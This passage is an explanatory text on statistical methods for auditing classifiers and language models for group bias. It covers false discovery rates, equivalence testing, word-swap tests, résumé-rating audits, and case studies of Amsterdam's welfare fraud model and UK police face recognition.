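The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. A tester who only wants a list of subgroups to investigate can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged subgroups that were flagged wrongly. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this weaker guarantee is enough for flagging, since wrongly flagging a subgroup does less harm than wrongly certifying good performance.

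The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses to flag subgroups. Each subgroup gets a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if no true gap exists. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th a limit of k × α/m, where m is the number of subgroups and α is the permitted false discovery rate. The tester finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that subgroup and every one before it.

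With 1,590 subgroups and a false discovery rate of 10%, the fiftieth-smallest p-value has to be no more than 50 × 0.1/1,590, or 0.0031. If exactly 50 subgroups meet their limits, the tester flags all 50 and can expect about five or fewer of those flags to be false. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag only subgroups with p-values of 0.00006 or less.

But nobody knows which five are false, so the flag alone is weak evidence for a complaint about one particular subgroup. If no subgroup is mistreated, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate is the probability of flagging anyone at all, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. That paper tested the procedure on 26 separate groups. The usual guarantee may not apply to overlapping subgroups, because it requires tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

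### Borrowing strength from related subgroups

A tester with only ten records of blue women over 60 may have thousands of records of other blue people, women and people over 60. A hierarchical model uses the related groups to predict the subgroup's rate, then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the subgroup's own rate:

estimate = (n × own rate + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

The weight k is large if other subgroups' rates have been close to their predictions. If the model predicts 50%, k is 40, and the lender approved three of the ten women, the estimate is (3 + 20)/50, or 46%. Using the prediction makes the estimate more stable and, for most subgroups, should also make it more accurate.

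The model is least accurate for a subgroup that the lender treats unlike any related group, which is the kind of discrimination that tests of combinations are meant to find. If the lender refused all ten women, the estimated approval rate would still be 40%. With 400 refusals and no approvals, it would be about 5%. Enough data would therefore correct the estimate, but only in a group large enough to test without the model.

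Ferrara and colleagues tried a related method, replacing their default prior with one based on the same subgroup's training records. The strongest version narrowed the interval for the two girls from [−19.0, +48.8] points to [−19.5, 0.0]. Two people can't provide that much information, so nearly all of the narrowing came from the prior. The prior also used the outcomes in the training records rather than the classifier's decisions, so it assumed that the classifier reproduces the historical gap, which is part of what the test is meant to check.

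### Collecting more cases on purpose

The surest remedy for a small sample is to look for members of the subgroup deliberately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they assembled portraits of African and European politicians. A tester who suspects a gap in one subgroup then needs records for 150 of its members rather than 15,000 random records. If a bank already holds the applications, this may take little more than a database query. It takes more work when somebody has to establish the correct answer for each case, and people in small minorities may have good reasons not to want their details collected.

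Sometimes a subgroup is missing from the data entirely. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, found that the German credit data contain no single women, so no statistical method can measure from those records how a classifier treats them. Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting more data where possible and relying on individual fairness where the people can't be found.

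Deliberate data collection also can't cover every combination of attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These combine into 2,592 subgroups, so at 150 people each the audit would need nearly 390,000 records, even without a correction for multiple tests. The tester has to choose which subgroups matter most, and choosing before seeing the results also reduces the number of tests to correct for.

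### When a test finds nothing

A non-significant result doesn't show that a classifier is fair. If the lender approves 20% of a subgroup and 30% of everyone else, a test on 50 subgroup members has only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap. Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons for a clean audit, all of which produce the same report: there is no disparity, the audit covered the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small.

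Scores that allow for uncertainty can hide the same problem. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The subgroup of 400 with a six-point gap scores 1.7 points, and the subgroup of 50 scores zero. This makes training less likely to sacrifice accuracy to correct random noise. But a tester who averages the scores over all subgroups can lower the average just by dividing people into groups so small that their gaps score zero.

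Himmelreich and colleagues distinguish an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, from a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Both require accuracy of at least c in every subgroup, and both calculate

accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n)

An optimistic test passes the model unless the upper end of the interval for its accuracy is below the required minimum, c, for some subgroup. A pessimistic test passes it only if the lower end is above c for every subgroup. Suppose c is 70% and the model is right for 65% of a subgroup. With 50 members, the interval runs from 54% to 76%, so the model passes the optimistic test. With 1,000 members and the same accuracy, the upper end is 67.5% and the model fails. A company judged by the optimistic test therefore has a reason not to collect more data.

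In experiments on standard data sets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that the optimist's score tended to rise with more data, which suggests that the incentive may be harmless. But they also trained the models on the extra data, which made them more accurate. A company that collects extra records only for testing doesn't get that benefit, so the incentive could still be harmful there.

### Testing for equivalence

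To show that a classifier is fair enough, a tester has to start by assuming it isn't. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine have nearly the same effect. The tester first sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. The classifier passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance, and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. Using a 90% interval keeps the risk of wrongly passing a classifier at 5%.

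The table applies this to the lender that approves 30% of applicants in general, with a tolerance of ten points in either direction.

| Members approved | Gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 0 | −16.9 to +16.9 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 108 of 400 | −3 | −6.7 to +0.7 | Not significant | Pass |
| 2,800 of 10,000 | −2 | −2.7 to −1.3 | Significant | Pass |
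| 18 of 100 | −12 | −18.3 to −5.7 | Significant | Insufficient information |
| 60 of 400 | −15 | −17.9 to −12.1 | Significant | Fail |

The ordinary test gives the first two subgroups the same result, although only the second provides good evidence of fairness. It also flags the third, where the gap is real but small. Equivalence testing gives the lender a reason to collect more data, because more data narrows the interval and makes a fair classifier more likely to pass.

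A tolerance can also apply to a ratio. Huang and Hooker turn the four-fifths rule into a requirement that the interval for the ratio lie between 0.80 and 1.25. They used equivalence tests on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and all 34 failed. Drivers in mostly minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes with comparable risk, though the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk. The usual margins of error are calculated as if prices varied at random, but a pricing algorithm always quotes the same customer the same price. Huang and Hooker had to correct for this, which changed some margins by a factor of up to 2.6.

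Proving that a lender treats a small subgroup fairly takes even more people than finding a gap. If the lender treats the subgroup exactly like everyone else, the subgroup needs about 180 members for the lender to have an 80% chance of passing a test with a tolerance of ten points, and about 720 with a tolerance of five points. A regulator who demands a pass for every subgroup needs no correction for multiple tests, because a lender that mistreats one subgroup still has to pass the test on that subgroup. But with ten separate subgroups and an 80% chance of passing each test, a perfectly fair lender has only an 11% chance of passing them all.

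## Testing classifiers that read text

A tester can change the race on a loan application by editing one field, but film reviews and résumés reveal race or sex through names, words such as "Pakistani" or "woman", and style. Deleting the names leaves the other clues in place. According to *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (2025), the language of a résumé is the most informative clue to the writer's gender, and employers filling male-dominated jobs are less likely to hire women whose cover letters sound less feminine. A tester therefore has to decide which words reveal the attribute, then change them without otherwise changing the text's meaning.

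### Swapping one word, then two

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, present a tool that does this for pairs of attributes. HInter works in four steps:

1. It takes word pairs such as "man" and "woman" from a dictionary. Souani and colleagues built theirs from 150,000 annotated social media posts, with 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for body.
2. It looks for a text that contains words for two attributes, say race and gender, and makes three copies. One has a new race word, one has a new gender word, and one has both.
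3. It rejects any copy whose grammatical structure differs from the original's.
4. It runs the classifier on the original and the remaining copies. If the copy with both changes gets a different answer from the original, HInter reports bias. If neither single change alters the answer, it calls the bias hidden.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to classify a film review as positive or negative. The review says there is a special heaven for people who make the world laugh, and that British moviegoers will recognise an actor from the comedy duo Cannon and Ball.

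| Who goes to heaven | Who recognises the actor | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | British moviegoers | Negative |
| People | Pakistani moviegoers | Negative |
| Trans women | British moviegoers | Negative |
| Trans women | Pakistani moviegoers | Positive |

A test that changed one attribute at a time would have found nothing here.

HInter checks grammar by labelling each word's part of speech and its relation to the other words, then comparing the labels in the original and altered texts sentence by sentence. It allows a longer replacement, so "man" can become "disabled man", but it rejects a copy that has "him" where the original has "his". The check rejected 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts. Souani and colleagues say that without it, developers would face about ten false alarms for every real failure. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every failure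 on a rejected text as a false alarm. Grammarly scored the rejected texts only about five points below their originals, so some were probably usable.

An altered text can pass the check even though its meaning has changed. Pakistani audiences are less likely than British ones to know a British comedy act, so the altered review makes an odder claim than the original. In another published example, HInter changes "people" to "non-masculine people" and a reviewer's description of a cartoon from "funny and cute" to "funny and manly". Here "manly" describes the cartoon, so a change in the model's answer may show little about how the model treats people.

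### Results for 18 models

Souani and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 16 smaller models that they had trained on legal texts. All of these models are now old. Changing two attributes of an input together altered the model's answer in 14.61% of cases, and tests that changed only one attribute at a time missed 16.62% of those. The missed cases make up about 2.4% of the inputs with two changes (14.61% × 16.62%), or one in 41.

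The averages combine very different tasks. The table compares GPT-3.5 with BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained separately for each legal task.

| Task | Possible labels | GPT-3.5: answers changed | Share hidden | BERT: answers changed | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 7.1% | 28.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| US Supreme Court cases, by issue | 14 | 21.3% | 19.6% | 2.3% | 13.2% |
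| European human rights cases, by article violated | 11 | 59.0% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| EU laws, by subject | 100 | 91.0% | 0.5% | 20.3% | 7.5% |

Some of these tasks are much easier to fail than others. For a film review, the model picks one of two labels. For an EU law, it lists every subject that applies, and any difference between the lists for the original and altered texts counts as bias. If swapping two words had an independent 2% chance of changing each of the 100 labels, the list would change 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, of the time. GPT-3.5 also scored only 31% on this task, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong labels. A model that is partly guessing will change its answers for many reasons, so the 91% is poor evidence of prejudice.

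### How much of this is instability

The researchers turned off random sampling, which removes most of the variation between runs on the same text. But an answer near the cutoff can still change when any word does. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if its score is above 0.50, the original scores 0.44, and each of two word swaps adds 0.04. Either swap alone gives 0.48 and both together give 0.52, so HInter reports a hidden bias. But combining the swaps adds no more than the sum of their separate effects, and changing "film" to "movie" might also have added 0.04.

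The proportion of hidden cases doesn't settle the matter. Imagine that GPT-3.5 ignored the group words completely and answered each of the four versions of a review at random, with the same chance p of saying "positive". Among the reviews where the double change altered the answer, the hidden share would average

(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2

This is between 25% and 50% whatever p is, even if p varies from review to review. The figure for film reviews was 28%, which is compatible with pure noise. For the EU laws, suppose every rewriting changed the list 90% of the time, independently of the others. Both single changes would then leave the list unchanged in only 1% of cases. The actual hidden share was 0.5%, but this low figure should not be taken as evidence that single-attribute tests catch nearly everything.

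A better control is to change words unrelated to identity. For each review in which HInter swaps two group words, the tester would also make a copy with two neutral swaps, such as "film" to "movie" and "recognise" to "remember". Souani and colleagues report no such control. Suppose that, in 1,000 reviews, the group swaps changed 70 of the classifier's answers and the neutral swaps changed 50. The difference is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points if the two sets of results are independent, so it could be due to chance. The tester can compare the numbers of hidden cases in the same way.

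The neutral words need to be about as unusual as the group words. "Non-masculine people" is a much rarer phrase than "people", and a model may react to the rarity. It also helps to record the direction of each change, because prejudice becomes a more likely explanation if the group words turn positive answers into negative ones more often than the neutral words do. The control only estimates a rate, so it can't show which of the 70 changed answers were discriminatory. If both kinds of swap alter 7% of answers, the model has a reliability problem, which matters just as much to a job applicant whose result changes with a synonym.

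### Language models that rate job applicants

Tests of chatbots that rate résumés can also give conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

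In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2026) audited 13 models from eight companies. He wrote three fictitious résumés: a strong one for a finance director, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) manager and a weak one for a senior vice president in fraud prevention. He told each model to act as an experienced recruiter and rate the applicant from 1 to 100. Only the name and email address varied, and the names suggested a black, Hispanic or white man or woman. He submitted each named résumé to each model three times, each time in a new chat. As a baseline, he also submitted each résumé six times with the name and email address redacted.

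The table gives some of the differences from that baseline, in points.

| Model and résumé | Black women | Black men | Hispanic women | Hispanic men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HR | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −3.3 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HR | +2.0 | −6.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud | −20.8 | −18.8 | −23.8 | −17.1 | −8.3 | −21.4 |
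| OpenAI o4-mini, fraud | +6.4 | +9.3 | +2.5 | +3.5 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | +5.0 | +3.2 | +6.2 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3, HR | −2.3 | −3.8 | −1.4 | −4.7 | −2.4 | −6.3 |

No group got the lowest ratings in every case. For the same HR résumé, one Gemini model marked down white men most and the other marked down black men most. Some models gave every applicant a lower rating when the résumé included a name, while Claude gave higher ratings.

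A model can rate résumés lower when they have a name and still treat the groups equally. The baseline is an average of six ratings, so if those happen to be high, all six groups look penalised. Gemini 2.5 Flash's six baseline ratings for the HR résumé varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem. That model's HR ratings for white men were about ten points below the average for the other five groups, which a high baseline can't explain.

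Webster made 18 comparisons for each model, or 234 in all, so about 12 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. He therefore applied a Bonferroni correction within each model. The results for white men in the HR rows for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3 remain significant after the correction, but the one for black men with Gemini 2.5 Pro does not. Even the results that remain significant apply only to the one HR résumé that was submitted repeatedly, and another HR manager's résumé might produce a different pattern.

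Effect sizes can make these results look more dramatic than they are. Webster used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Mistral's penalty of 6.3 points for white men gives d = 6.9, while Gemini's penalty of 21.4 points for white men with the fraud résumé gives only 1.5, because the spread was about 0.9 points for Mistral and about 14 for Gemini. Mistral must have given nearly every white man the same rating, about 85, and dividing by such a small spread makes almost any gap look enormous. An employer would learn more from the gap in points, or from how often it takes someone off a shortlist.

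Webster's design could also provide a control like the neutral swap. If changing "Jamal" to "Tyrone" moves a rating as much as changing "Jamal" to "Brad" does, the model is probably reacting to individual names rather than to race. Names also suggest class and region, so some of these reactions are expected.

### When equal scores mean nothing

Grok 3 appeared to be one of the fairest models in the audit. It rated the finance and HR résumés 92 with nearly every name. But it also gave 92 to the redacted fraud résumé. When Webster submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs, Grok 3 rated the fraud applicant 92 and the finance applicant 89 for the HR post.

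Webster then tried two résumés from a restaurant worker who wanted to be a finance director. One was plain, and the other was full of financial terms, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. GPT-4o rated both at 10, while Grok rated the plain one at 15 and the other at 92. Like the admissions program that rejects everyone, a model that rates nearly every applicant highly can pass a fairness test. Webster therefore recommends testing whether a model can tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones before interpreting its fairness results. Submitting mismatched résumés is an easy way to do this.

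### Effects specific to black men

Webster also summarises two larger experiments that did find a consistent pattern. In a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, language models favoured résumés with white-associated names over those with black-associated names in 85% of tests, and the bias was strongest against black men. An and co-authors reported in 2025 that several leading models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to black men.

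Testing race alone would understate a penalty that applies only to black men, because the average for black applicants includes women. If a model subtracts two points for black men only, and half the applicants of each race are men, the racial gap is one point. An and co-authors suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias may have dealt with simple gender stereotypes and missed those about combinations of race and gender. That is plausible, but an audit of ratings can't establish why a model produces them.

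Webster's audit doesn't show a general penalty for black men. It covered newer models, but it used only three résumés, so it could easily miss a small average effect that a large experiment would detect.

### Questions about stereotypes

Some tests ask a model to draw conclusions about two people instead of rating one. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) used 8,112 questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one, a black man and then a white woman approach the narrator, and the model must answer who was trying to buy drugs. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A longer version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted drugs, so the correct answer becomes the woman.

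On the short questions about race and gender, five of the six models correctly declined to choose at least 99% of the time, while Llama 3 did so only 24% of the time. The five better models declined less often, 82% to 91% of the time, on questions that combined race with social class, such as one about a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist. When the longer versions gave the answer, all six models were more accurate if it fitted the stereotype (72% to 80%) than if it contradicted it (58% to 67%).

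For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse, with five models more accurate when the answer contradicted the stereotype. This finding is doubtful because, for all six models, the published accuracy on those questions matches the bias score, a different measure, to two decimal places. One column may be a copy of the other. The bias scores are close to the maximum for five models that answered 84% to 93% of the questions correctly, probably because nearly all the correct answers in this set counted as stereotyped. If so, a model that made no mistakes would also get a very high bias score.

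The study's one control for instability was to put 448 of the questions to each model 20 times. Five models gave their most common answer at least 96% of the time on average, compared with 73% for Llama 3. Gemma 3 was the most consistent, at 99.7%, but its answers were correct only 88% of the time, so it often repeated the same mistakes. Repeating the questions can rule out randomness between runs as the cause of a difference, but neutral swaps would still be needed to show whether a model would react just as strongly to a neutral change of wording.

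### Discrimination by dialect

A text can suggest the writer's race even if it contains no names or words for a group. In African American English, "I be checking the accounts" means the speaker checks them regularly. That sentence contains no words that HInter's dictionary could swap, and redacting an applicant's name doesn't change the dialect.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and compared what the models concluded about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. Yet they expressed fairly positive views when asked explicitly about African Americans. Training on human preferences, a common way of making models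 less offensive, widened the gap between the views models expressed openly and how they judged speakers. A test that inserts "black" or "white" into a sentence mostly measures the views a model expresses openly, so a model can pass it and still discriminate by dialect.

Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so these results don't show how large the effect is in current ones. To find out, a tester can write each application in both dialects, keep the qualifications the same and compare the ratings. This changes many more words than a name swap does, so the control has to change about as many. It could be the standard version rewritten in a more casual style or in a different regional dialect, such as Appalachian English. If the model marks all the non-standard versions down equally, it is penalising informal language in general, which would still disadvantage speakers of African American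 English. An employer could perhaps defend that penalty for a job that involves writing formal reports, but hardly for a job as a cook.

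## Testing a classifier after deployment

A classifier can start to discriminate after passing a fairness test, even if nobody changes its code. Suppose a lender approves everyone with high savings, and half of the older applicants and half of the younger ones qualify when the classifier is tested. Rents then rise, and the share of younger applicants with high savings falls to 35%. The gap in approval rates has grown from zero to 15 points.

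Someone may also move the threshold, the score above which the classifier approves or flags a person. Two groups can have equal shares of people above one threshold and very unequal shares above another, so a test result at one threshold may not hold at another.

Staff can introduce discrimination when they act on a model's output, and a test of the model alone will not detect it. Suppose a fraud model flags 10% of green claimants and 10% of purple claimants. If caseworkers dismiss half the flags on green claimants but only a fifth of those on purple claimants, the office investigates 5% of green claimants and 8% of purple claimants.

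The evidence also becomes one-sided. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, and a fraud team mostly finds errors in the files it opens. Ordinary business records are therefore not enough to test for equal opportunity.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam built a classifier called Smart Check to predict which welfare applications were worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is by investigative journalists who obtained the code and had the city run their tests on its records. The model used 15 features, none of which stated gender, nationality or ethnicity. It sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation, and investigators could demand bank statements or visit people at home.

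The city trained the model on past investigations. Caseworkers had judged more than half of those applications worth investigating, but they normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model, and their results are not all consistent.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
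| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate after deployment because it requires only the results of the investigations and the number of applicants, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

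The city's choice makes the gap look smaller, though. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by the false positive share, but 70% worse off by the false positive rate. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants but only 40% of non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could therefore be wrongly flagged, even though each of those who could be ran a higher risk. The 40% depends on caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

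Before using the model on incoming applications, the city ran it on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Human experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. After finding a bias against migrants, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants worth investigating and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants with nothing to investigate. It then used the new model on all incoming applications during a pilot in the summer of 2023.

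| Stage | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without a model | Women, and apparently Dutch nationals |
| Original model, before the pilot | People without Dutch citizenship, by 30%, and people with a non-Western nationality, by almost 100% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western nationals almost equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, by 22%, and Dutch nationals |

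The reweighting had worked on the gap it targeted, but in the pilot the gap reversed. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but they mostly increased and were barely more likely than before to find anything wrong. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations largely to a threshold that was too low, which makes sense because the model was trained on mostly suspicious files. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer applications, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the staff who judged the flagged applications may have applied different standards.

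Chance is another possible explanation. Lighthouse Reports' account gives percentages without the numbers of applicants behind them. If the pilot had covered 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and had wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the margin of error on that 2.2-point difference would be about 2.8 points.

The correction also widened two gaps that the city's chosen measure didn't show, the gap in false discovery rates and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. When groups differ in how many people are worth investigating, an imperfect model can't equalise all the measures, but a more accurate model can still reduce several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict between measures when it describes it as mathematically guaranteed.

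The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists the system as out of use. It also describes how one employee reviewed each flag, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the finding that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. Anyone who read only that finding would not learn what happened in the pilot.

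### The threshold in UK police face searches

British police use face recognition to identify people in images from sources such as security cameras and phones. The software compares each image with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns a list of possible matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 searches a month, and officers must review the matches and find other evidence before acting on them.

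The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025). The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 study for London's Metropolitan Police. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. The right person was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false. The table shows how often these false matches occurred and, in its second column, the share of correct matches the software found.

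| Threshold | Correct match found | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

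At 0.80 the rate for Black subjects as a whole was 5.5%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian subjects the men had the higher rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Reporting results by race and by sex separately would have shown that women and Black people did worse, but not how much of the problem fell on Black women.

The choice between ratios and differences matters here too. From 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's rate to white women's falls from about 100 to about five, but the gap grows from less than ten points to 57. The ratio of 100 is also very uncertain, because white women's rate of 0.1% at 0.80 represents about one false match.

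The sample is effectively smaller than 3,914 searches because each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, and software that confuses a woman with somebody else in one photograph will often do so in others. The laboratory's standard error for Black women at 0.80 is 2.6 points, roughly twice what it would be if the searches were independent. The rate could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for white women.

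At the highest threshold, 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 99.0% of the Asian men in the collection and only 83.0% of the Black men. At 0.85, the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences in false matches not statistically significant, and it counts any system without significant differences as equitable. The test included only 60 Black women, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. An equivalence test would have been a better basis for the claim.

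A false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the crime image. The two usually belong to the same group, so the harm to each group depends on who is searched for as well as on the software. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as those arrested. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the falsely matched people at the top of the list. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those matches.

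### What the police did with the result

Police chiefs had known of the problem for more than a year before the results came out. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to show that the laboratory's findings reached the chiefs in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

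That fall looks much worse than the laboratory's figures, in which raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the rate of correct matches by less than two percentage points. The laboratory test used clear photographs, and real crime images are often blurred, so correct matches get lower scores. But the fall from 56% to 14% includes false matches that police avoided as well as correct ones that they lost. Without separate counts, nobody can say how much the fairer setting reduced correct matches.

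The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. The Home Office says the software, at its operational setting, finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the collection. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the collection returned a false match.

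The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the software dates from 2020 and its maker has updated it several times since.

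The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectorate found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead rather than evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. This weakens the argument that human review makes up for the bias. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the same inspection, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with 74% returning at least one possible match. If that is right, the stricter setting has probably not been restored.

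In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test a replacement algorithm in operation early the next year, but the replacement is late. According to the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, forces can start using it "from next year", meaning 2027. The department now describes the new algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than a spokesperson's statement in December 2025 that it had "no statistically significant bias". The department also plans to require independent bias testing and to set up a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened a parliamentary investigation into police technology, including concerns about biased face recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

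### Sending matched applications

An outsider can test a live system by submitting pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the protected attribute, as researchers did with résumés in 2004. This tests the whole process, including the staff. Suppose a tester sends a lender 400 pairs. In 30 pairs only the green applicant gets a loan, and in 14 only the purple one does. If race made no difference, each of these 44 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so the tester calculates

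(30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 2.4

A z-statistic above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The overall gap in approval rates is only four percentage points (16 of 400). If the rates of 30% and 26% had come from two unrelated samples of 400, the margin of error would have been about six points, and the tester would not have found a significant difference. Pairing helps because it removes the differences between applicants, which are usually much larger than the effect of race.

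The method suits job advertisements and loan enquiries better than welfare, where a false application may be a crime. A welfare office can instead run altered copies of real applications through the model privately, but this does not test what the caseworkers do.

### Logging every stage

To see where a gap arises, an organisation has to record more than the final decision. A useful log contains the score, the threshold, the model version, what the employee did with the output, the eventual outcome and, where the law permits, the person's groups. The fraud office in the earlier example could then see that the classifier flags 10% of claimants in each group and that the difference appears when staff dismiss flags. Police searches are hard to audit without such records, and according to CaraComp, British forces did not always log their searches.

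A log still lacks outcomes for people the model never selected, but an office can estimate them by checking a random sample of those people. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 of 1,000 claimants in each group, and investigators find 60 real errors among those flagged in each. The office then checks a random 90 of the 900 unflagged claimants in each group and counts each error it finds there as ten when estimating the total.

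| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among flagged claimants | 60 | 60 |
| Errors found in the random check | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated errors the model missed | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all errors that the model caught | 75% | 50% |

The flags look identical in the two groups, but the model is missing many more errors by purple claimants. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two and six errors, so the office would need to check more claims at random before acting on them. Random checks also mean investigating people whom nobody suspects. To run a similar test, a lender would have to approve some applicants whom it expects to default.

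### Looking at the data repeatedly

A company that monitors a classifier will want to check the figures every week instead of waiting for a planned sample size, but repeated checks with an ordinary significance test raise the risk of a false alarm. If the classifier is fair, the risk of at least one false alarm is 5% with a single check, about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks of the growing data, and about 32% with 50.

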